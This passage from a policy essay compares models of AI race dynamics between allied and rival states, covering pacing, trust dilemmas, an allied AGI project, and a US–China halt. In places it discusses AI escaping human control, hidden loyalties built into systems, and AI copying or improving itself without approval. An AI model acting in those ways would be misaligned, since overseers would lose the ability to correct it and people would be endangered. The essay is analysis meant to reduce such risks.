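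Pacing also works less well if developers cannot see each other's progress. AI companies use their newest systems internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A developer that secretly speeds up from g to 1 gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. If the rival then starts to race, the lead stops growing but does not shrink. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even if the delay is very short, and above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay.

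One remedy is to place outside evaluators in the companies, so that each side learns of the other's progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Friendly countries could probably agree to this more easily than enemies, who would worry that the evaluators were spies.

### Friends may be happier to race together

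Fudenberg and Koh model companies, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They do not discuss friendship, but β, the harm a developer suffers from its rival's progress, resembles one part of enmity. If friendship means a smaller β, their model implies that friends may be less willing to pace.

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.10 and time is in years. The table compares two developers that do each other a lot of harm (β = 0.08) with two that do each other little harm (β = 0.02).

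| | β = 0.08 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | hazard below 1% a year | hazard below 4% a year |
| Racing or pacing | 1% to 5% | 4% to 5% |
| Only pacing | above 5% | above 5% |

If racing carries a 2 percent risk of disaster each year, the more competitive pair could agree to pace their development and face no risk. The friendlier pair would race indefinitely, with an 18 percent chance of disaster within ten years and the certainty of it eventually.

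This is because rivals with a high β gain little from racing each other, since the other's progress cancels most of the benefit of a state's own. They lose little by slowing down, and they fear the threat of a renewed race. Friends keep most of the benefit of their own progress, so they lose more by slowing down and the threat of a race worries them less.

This holds even if the friends choose separately. If two developers are tied at the edge of safety, one that races forever earns at least the joint-racing payoff whatever the other does. It is already at the front, so the other cannot make the hazard any worse, and the most harm the other can do is to keep up. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either developer can therefore gain by abandoning a pacing agreement. A smaller β makes joint racing more valuable relative to pacing, but it does not affect the upper cutoff, (1 −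 g)α, because a developer that slows down alone suffers from its rival's progress in any case.

In this example, a smaller β does not help even when progress is hidden, although it makes a secret lead worth less. With a hazard of 4.5 percent a year and a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing can survive a delay of up to 21 years under Fudenberg and Koh's formula when β is 0.08, but only 11 years when β is 0.02. The lengths mean little because the inputs are invented, but the friendlier pair again has the more fragile agreement. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh with a different model, also finds that cooperation is easier to sustain when a rival's progress does more harm.

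These results are compatible with the models in which lower enmity reduces risk, because the developers in them hurry for different reasons. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the technology is a single prize that is worth the same whenever it arrives. A team cuts corners only to stop someone else from winning, so a team that does not mind who wins has no reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each advance brings more profit, so developers have a reason to hurry even without competitors. Friendly countries may therefore still hurry to get the benefits of AI, even if friendship removes their fear of losing to each other.

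Friendly governments would probably be more cautious than the friendly companies in this example. In the model, a developer loses only its future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also considered the harm to society. For a government, that harm would include the death of its own people. The worry is more serious if governments leave the pace to companies, or if they think more about economic growth than about extinction.

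Friends could also offset the effect by speeding up safety work. In the example, the friendlier pair will pace only once the hazard reaches 4 percent. If the two shared enough safety research to raise g from 0.5 to 0.875, that threshold would fall to 1 percent, the same as for the more competitive pair. This would be a very large improvement, and Fudenberg and Koh do not say how developers might achieve it, because they treat g as fixed. In their model, faster safety progress always favours pacing. It does not cause the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe, because it slows the build-up of danger without making any particular risky system safer to use.

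### Trust that the other side will stop

Friendship may also affect what each side believes about the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms are developing a dangerous technology. Each can permanently stop, but its rival finds out only after a random delay. Each firm also thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. In the version about trust, the technology is already so dangerous that each firm would like to stop if the other did.

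The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- If trust is low, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- If trust is intermediate, both might stop at an agreed moment, but both might also race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- If trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

The trust needed for this can be modest. With the paper's example settings and an average delay of two units of time, trust counts as low if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational, and high if it thinks the chance is more than about 17 percent. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. But the example assumes an extreme hazard, with disaster expected after about one unit of time, which makes stopping very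 attractive. People who think the danger is small or distant would need more trust.

Allies are more likely than enemies to believe that the other would honour an agreement to stop. This trust works against the effect of a smaller β, and which effect matters more depends on why the developers are racing. Friendship should help a great deal if each would like to slow down but doubts that the other would follow, but if both prefer to go fast, trusting each other is no reason to stop.

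Better monitoring cannot always replace trust. When two firms plan to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster news strengthens this temptation by shortening the wait. In the paper's example, if each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, they can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it arrives somewhat faster, the agreement fails and both race to disaster. Stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6.

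### Sharing knowledge of capabilities

Friendly countries also have to decide how much to tell each other and the rest of the world about how advanced their AI is. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins the race. They expect luck to matter most early on, when nobody knows which method will work, and less towards the end. On this view, states should be open about their capabilities early in a race but may be safer keeping them private near the finish.

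Their example of safe secrecy is South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. South Africa assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, but it hid its progress, and its rivals did not start a race. Their example of safe openness is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to compete. Like their Cold War cases, these examples fit the theory but do not test it. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, may have been unable to build a bomb.

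The treaty also suggests that a leading state can get others to hold back by sharing knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes the treaty as a bargain in which nuclear powers shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to pursue nuclear weapons. The paper models a similar deal for other technologies, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides would keep to the deal out of self-interest, without anyone to enforce it. But the paper finds that when being ahead is very valuable, such a deal can prevent a race for some gaps between the two states but not for others.

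Both kinds of sharing are hard to limit to friendly countries. Stafford and colleagues point out that if hacking makes secrets impossible to keep, a hostile state that is behind in AI could become capable, and the risk could rise sharply.

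## The case for an allied lead over rivals, and the replies

In most models of an AI race, the developers want the same things and differ mainly in how capable they are. People who want a friendly bloc to be the first to reach superintelligence think the developers also differ in what they would do with it. They argue that democracies with a comfortable lead could take more care than a rival would, keep the technology away from people who would abuse it, and set terms for everyone else.

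### Why a lead might lower the risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had far better technology than an Iraqi army of about the same size. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI systems would do decades of military research in a few years. He thinks the leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

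The part of Aschenbrenner's argument most relevant to extinction is that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. At some point the developer may need to stop for six months to make sure it can control them, or to move much of its computing power from capabilities to alignment. A developer with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but a two-month lead would be too short. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this point, because when capabilities are public in the model, the leader's level of safety rises in proportion to its lead.

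Aschenbrenner also wants to keep superintelligence from dictators and terrorists. A dictator with an obedient robot army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or revolt and might rule forever, which would be a catastrophe that people would survive. Terrorists, or a state such as North Korea, might use a stolen system to design new biological weapons, which is a more direct route to extinction. But a lead does little to prevent theft. Aschenbrenner says China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, and better security would help whether or not the laboratories also sped up.

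His last argument is that the hope for a safety treaty is "fanciful". He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently, so each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the others to do the same. He would rather have the United States get ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, which he thinks ultimately rested on American military power.

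The American lead over China is about seven months on Epoch AI's average, which falls between the two leads that Aschenbrenner compares. That might allow one long pause, but it would leave little time for a second. Anthropic and OpenAI are close together at the front, so a company that stopped for six months would probably fall behind an American competitor before a Chinese one caught up. To use the lead for safety, the US government would have to hold back all of the leading American companies at once.

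Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar case, but his emphasis has changed. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote in *The Manhattan Trap*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he called for export controls to keep the United States ahead.

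By January 2026 Amodei was writing more about whether anyone could handle the technology. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes his essay from that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a warning about imminent risks. In it, Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", and doubted that existing political systems were mature enough for such power (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Later that year he and other company heads called for pacing. Someone can want both pacing and a lead, since a developer that is ahead gives up less by slowing down. But the same companies would have to act differently under a plan to win quickly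 than under a plan to slow down.

### Being overtaken and losing control

Rendall and colleagues reply that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: a rival might overtake it, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether.

The first danger is that at most one side can win the race, and it may not be the side that started it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that even the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually, a slightly better system will not be enough to dominate a rival. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and such a lead would be hard to keep. AI companies cannot yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, and a rival can train its own systems on the leader's outputs. Racing might therefore speed up both sides without changing the gap between them. But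 if no lead lasts, losing is less terrible than Aschenbrenner fears, and everyone has less reason to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman argue that his premise, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, also implies a greater risk of losing control. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, because rivals could otherwise keep up or step in. But a sudden jump would also leave the least time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. Losing control would also be more dangerous, because no army could stop a system capable of defeating every army in the world.

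Racing would also leave researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, this time is halved. Aschenbrenner's plan would recover some of it at the end, when the leader would stop. Time may well be worth more then, since researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves and use them as assistants. But the plan works only if the leader does stop, and the temptation to delay would be strongest at that point.

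Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They write that the Trump administration has declared that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

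Even a superintelligence under firm control could threaten the country that built it. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. The risk of a coup is separate from the risk of extinction, but it weakens the argument that a democracy should accept some risk of extinction to protect democracy.

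### Preventive attack and sabotage

A bloc that was about to gain a decisive advantage would give its rivals a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might strike data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. They argue that a state could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- **Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do.** But then they are not racing, and there is no need to race them.
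- **Its rivals cannot see how far it has got.** But large data centres and their power supply are very hard to hide.
- **Its rivals think they can win.** But then the race is close, and nobody has a lead to spend on safety.

The first answer is the weakest. Aschenbrenner does not claim that China is already racing at full speed. He expects it to "wake up" later, and a bloc could build its lead before then, but only if it did so quietly. A national campaign to win the race would not be quiet. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 reply to his essays, objects that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a struggle more likely.

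Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace by deterring states from trying to build superintelligence. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any state that tried would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first through covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles.

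Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in this but doubt that it would last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until a state could build dangerous systems without a large data centre that others could attack. AI might also make projects secure against sabotage and hacking, leaving only missiles. A state that wrongly believed its rival was hiding a project might then bomb a harmless building and start a nuclear war. The threat also deters only leaders who believe in it. They think it could, at best, allow time to reach an agreement.

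Other analysts doubt that a state would attack at all, for reasons beyond those given in the first section. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless, and cite similar doubts from Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND and from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If so, the state that is behind would have less to fear. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a state might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories.

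The risk of attack is therefore probably low for now and would be highest near the end of a race, if a large lead became obvious. That is also when Aschenbrenner wants the leader to pause. A long pause just short of superintelligence would help safety research, but it would give a frightened rival more time to strike.

A bloc could also prepare for dangerous AI without trying to win the AI race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI progresses.

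### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The claim that a race is inevitable usually rests on a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, then they will" has this structure.

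Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. They give each state a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They rate racing alone so low because a state that does so still risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

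These payoffs determine how much trust the states need. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, an agreement would still make sense even if inspectors missed a lot of cheating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma more gradually, starting with payoffs that a supporter of racing might choose and then changing one number at a time. The last column of the table, calculated from their payoffs, shows how confident each state must be in the other before it will hold back.

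| Payoffs | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never enough |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never enough |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

The percentages in the table are only illustrations, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. Making a race more dangerous for both sides does not end the prisoner's dilemma. The game changes only if racing alone becomes less attractive than mutual restraint, which Aschenbrenner would deny. He thinks a democracy that raced alone would have a large lead, plenty of time for safety work and a rival in no position to threaten it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what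 a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state would knowingly risk everyone's survival. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence, and its leaders estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They also estimate that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. If they think those outcomes are equally bad, they will accept the smaller risk and go ahead.

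The calculation is different for humanity as a whole. If China's system also had a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and escape meant extinction, the risk of extinction would be 2 percent (20 percent × 10 percent) if the United States held back. By going ahead, the United States would raise that risk to 10 percent in order to avoid being dominated. Friendship with the other country would change its decision. With the same numbers, and leaving aside the benefits of superintelligence, the United States would hold back if it considered domination by the other country less than about 44 percent as bad as extinction, as it might well do if that country were Britain.

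### When restraint is in a state's own interest

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that the same race can be either kind of game. In its model, two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller one, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c to the added danger.

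A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so the result depends on a single comparison:

- if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate;
- if it is less than c, both can keep to the normal pace, provided each expects the other to.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Accelerating is then worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, so two countries that count the danger as a loss of 1 will race, while two that count it as a loss of 3 can avoid a race. Friendly countries would share more of the benefits, which would raise B. If B were 8, accelerating would be worth only 0.5, and a loss of 1 would be enough to make restraint possible.

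In this model, a country always accelerates if it expects its rival to, because a second accelerating country is assumed to add no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If the second country did add danger, and that danger outweighed the gain from accelerating, it would do better to keep to the normal pace even if its rival accelerated.

They also consider a version in which AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries collect returns from ordinary AI until it does. With the first set of numbers and a danger cost of 1, countries can sustain restraint if the normal pace brings higher returns than accelerating alone until AGI arrives. The advantage has to be at least 0.11 a round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, but at least 1 if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close. If faster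 development brings higher profits before AGI arrives, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, those profits are a reason to accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a later RAND paper, also finds that growing risks from misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model a state either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which gives its AI a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if that state wins. They base the 15 percent on surveys of researchers. As before, W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win.

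The outcome depends on whether the laggard would join a pause, and on whether the leader would pause even if the laggard raced. Let P be the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let σ stand for how uncertain the technology is. Their conditions are:

- the laggard joins a pause if C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1
- the leader pauses alone if C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

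In these formulas, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.72), not enmity. If neither condition holds, both states race. If only the first holds, they may both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other. If only the second holds, the leader pauses and the laggard races. If both hold, both pause. The table gives the thresholds for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

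| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Laggard joins a pause if C is at least | Leader pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

A lead makes the leading state more willing to pause, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but makes the laggard less willing, because the laggard is unlikely to win unless it cuts corners. Suppose C is 2. If the states are level, they can agree to pause. If one has a moderate lead, the laggard will not agree to pause and the leader will not pause alone, so both race and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If the lead is large, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. The laggard then has about a 38 percent chance of winning, so the risk is about 6 percent.

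In this model, a large lead held by a careful leader is therefore much safer than a race, but a small lead can be worse than none. A less lopsided prize helps in every case. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, all six thresholds drop by between a third and about a half. The model probably overstates the appeal of a moratorium, though, because it assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that each state chooses only once.

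### What a sprint does to the total risk

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. An allied bloc has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence first. The risk of extinction is 10 percent if the bloc wins and 15 percent if its rival does, and war adds 1 percentage point to the total. The total risk, calculated as in the first section, is 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 percent. The bloc can raise its chance of being first to 80 percent by sprinting.

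| | Risk if the bloc wins | Risk if the rival wins | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sprint | 10% | 15% | 1% | 13% |
| Sprint, and nothing else changes | 10% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Sprint, and haste adds danger | 13% | 18% | 2% | 16% |
| Sprint, and the bloc spends its lead on safety | 7% | 18% | 2% | 11.2% |

The sprint shifts 20 percentage points of the probability of winning to the side whose AI is 5 points less dangerous, which lowers the total risk by only 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. In the third row, haste adds 3 points because it makes the AI more dangerous whoever wins, and the greater risk of war adds 1 more. The sprint is worthwhile only if these added dangers total less than 1 point.

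A defender of the lead would dispute the third row. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead is meant to give the bloc time to make its own system safer. If the bloc used that time to cut its risk to 7 percent, as in the last row, the sprint would lower the total risk even if the rival became more reckless and war became more likely.

A defender might also say that 15 percent is far too low for a reckless dictatorship. With all the added dangers in the third row, the sprint leaves the total risk unchanged if the rival's AI started with a 30 percent risk of causing extinction, three times the bloc's, and lowers the total if the rival's risk was higher. A risk that high would require the rival to be much less careful or competent than the bloc.

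The bloc could instead extend its lead without hurrying, by guarding its models better or restricting the rival's supply of chips. That would be closer to the second row, as long as the rival's response did not raise the risk of war by a full point.

The table also leaves out the possibility of an agreement. If both sides agree to slow down, and this halves every risk in the first row, the total falls to 6.5 percent. If the agreement fails because the rival cheats, and this gives the rival a 60 percent chance of being first and, through haste, raises the danger of its AI to 18 percent, the total is 4 + 10.8 + 1 = 15.8 percent. The agreement is better than carrying on as before if it has more than about a 30 percent chance of holding, and better than a sprint that adds no danger if that chance is above about 41 percent. It is better than the hasty sprint even if it is certain to fail. Aschenbrenner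 thinks the odds of a good enough treaty are slim, while Katzke and Futerman think that states which understood the danger would want to keep one.

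## Joint development by a group of friendly states

Friendly countries could pool their AI work, but no group of states has yet built frontier AI together, so most of the evidence on pooling comes from proposals. A detailed proposal shows what its author expects and which dangers the author thinks need a safeguard, but it cannot show how pooling would affect the risk of extinction.

### A plan for an allied project

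Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan for a project led by democracies, with a draft treaty. Forethought is a research organisation. Its model is Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. The main terms are:

- Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making chips.
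- The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that keep to the rules. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes.
- Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
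- Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, and would have to show that they were not teaching it to automate AI research. This would give the project a monopoly on the frontier.
- One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would build the AI under contract. Their training runs might be three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

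The United States could pass any ordinary decision alone, and nothing could pass without its approval. Any four of the other eight founders could block a major decision. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that giving allies real influence over only a few decisions should make the plan acceptable to the United States and limit bureaucracy.

The draft treaty's list of major decisions leaves out when to train a more capable model and when to pause, though both matter a great deal for the risk of extinction. A safety policy would cover them and would need two-thirds of the votes to pass, but the United States could set the pace of development within that policy.

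The allies would have a stronger way to stop the project through their control of the hardware. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI, but an ally could also use one if it thought the work had become too dangerous. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, says the United States might refuse such switches and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

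Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. They would get a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outsiders not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The plan keeps Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. If China stayed outside in good standing, it would get only about 1 percent of the equity, because countries would split half of the reserved 10 percent equally and half by population.

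Forethought thinks a joint project would be less likely than an American one to end in a dictatorship, because each member would insist on checks against the others. It would also have more legitimacy and share its benefits more widely. Pooled resources might give it a larger lead, which would make it easier to pause and would reduce the pressure to build dangerous military AI. But it would be more bureaucratic, so it might fall behind or make mistakes that let AI escape control, and its secrets would be harder to protect.

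The summary of the series says the plan would "significantly reduce catastrophic risk compared to a US-only project". It gives no estimate, and much of the expected gain is a lower risk of dictatorship, not of extinction. The plan's author has also become less sure that an international project is desirable. In the newsletter version, the author explains that an explosive acceleration of AI through better software now seems less likely, and that ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely to solve alignment.

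Getting the United States to join could be dangerous in itself. Allies could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, but Forethought says they might also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, supply China instead, or start a rival project that cuts corners. Carrying out these threats would make the countries less friendly and the race worse.

### How pooling could change the risk

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more sceptical. It concludes, very tentatively, that merging all Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good. Its reasons apply to most kinds of pooling.

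Pooling development should reduce racing within the bloc. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually mean less risk. But most American allies have no frontier developer, so adding them to a project would remove hardly any racers. The 2026 plan would instead remove racers through its ban on outside training, which would end the contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The United States could impose such a ban without allies, or use regulation to limit what companies do to get ahead. Some competition is also useful because, as the 2024 note points out, rival companies have reason to expose flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

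Combining the bloc's chips would probably speed up its work. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the bloc uses the time it gains and how China responds. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in 36 months and China in 43. If pooling chips lets the bloc get there in 30 months, its lead grows from seven months to 13. If China does not respond, the bloc can pause for six months, finish on the original date and still be seven months ahead. Forethought has this trade in mind when it accepts an earlier AGI in return for more control. The pause would also come near the end, when time for safety research is probably worth more. But if China responds with a national effort that also saves six months, the lead returns to seven months and both sides have had less time for safety research.

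The 2024 note expects China to respond this way. It adds that China might try to slow the bloc, for example by blockading Taiwan, and that bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas could cancel out the gain from shared chips. A bloc that merged to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

Pooling could also raise or lower the risk of theft. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more tempting target, and a very large one would have more staff and buildings to infiltrate. Keeping copies of the AI in several countries would increase the risk. If each of nine countries had an independent 3 percent chance a year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 24 percent.

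The 2026 plan deals with this by encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and giving each founder a part of the key. A method called Shamir's secret sharing can split a key into nine parts so that any six can rebuild it and any five reveal nothing. A thief would then have to steal from six countries instead of one. Some danger remains, because a data centre has to decrypt the model to run it, and researchers carry their knowledge of how it works with them.

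Members would also share safety findings, but countries can do that without building AI together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that even rivals could share methods that stop AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, as long as the methods reveal no commercial or military secrets. Joint development would therefore help most with sharing findings that are too sensitive to publish, such as a flaw that is hard to explain without describing the system that has it.

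The sceptical verdict of 2024 mainly reflects a fear of concentrated power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to notice a plot or a hidden loyalty built into its AI, and it could ignore its own checks once it became powerful enough. According to the note, a merger could raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI, and probably would not lower it much. The note's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thinks misalignment is more dangerous than that should give more weight to whether a merger speeds up the race, and less to who would hold power afterwards.

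### A national project with safety rules

The United States could also centralise AI development without its allies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether it should, but proposes rules that would make such a project less dangerous. The rules cover reporting dangers, pauses, an expert board, auditing, planning for international crises, verification research, and using AI to do AI research.

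The rules on pauses are the most specific. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line, but longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The project would also stop before and after the main part of training, before using a model internally, and before giving it more access or resources. At each stop, the team would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet produce such evidence for very advanced systems, so following the rules would probably cause long delays.

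An allied project could adopt the same rules, and Forethought's plan needs something like them because it leaves members to write the safety policy. Allies might also make the rules harder to ignore. In a national project, Congress would give the board its authority and the president could order a halt, but everyone with the power to stop the work would belong to one country. A foreign government with that power would not depend on American politics.

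Neither kind of project solves the problem of an outside rival. A single project can pause without losing to another American company, but its leaders may still fear losing to China. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that if the United States has to pause for safety, it should tell China, show evidence of the danger if possible, and start negotiating a treaty.

### A halt that includes China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks no group of friendly states should build superintelligence now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China, possibly for decades. The two countries would start as the only members of the agreement's executive council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check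 that the other was complying.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the agreement would allow. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

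Limits on computing would not be enough, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After five years at that pace, a training run at the limit could achieve what takes about 243 times as much computing today. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, though countries could keep using existing systems and develop narrow ones such as self-driving cars.

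MIRI's preference follows from how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate four possible futures by the amount of each kind of risk they involve:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to halt AI, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
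| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deter each other with sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

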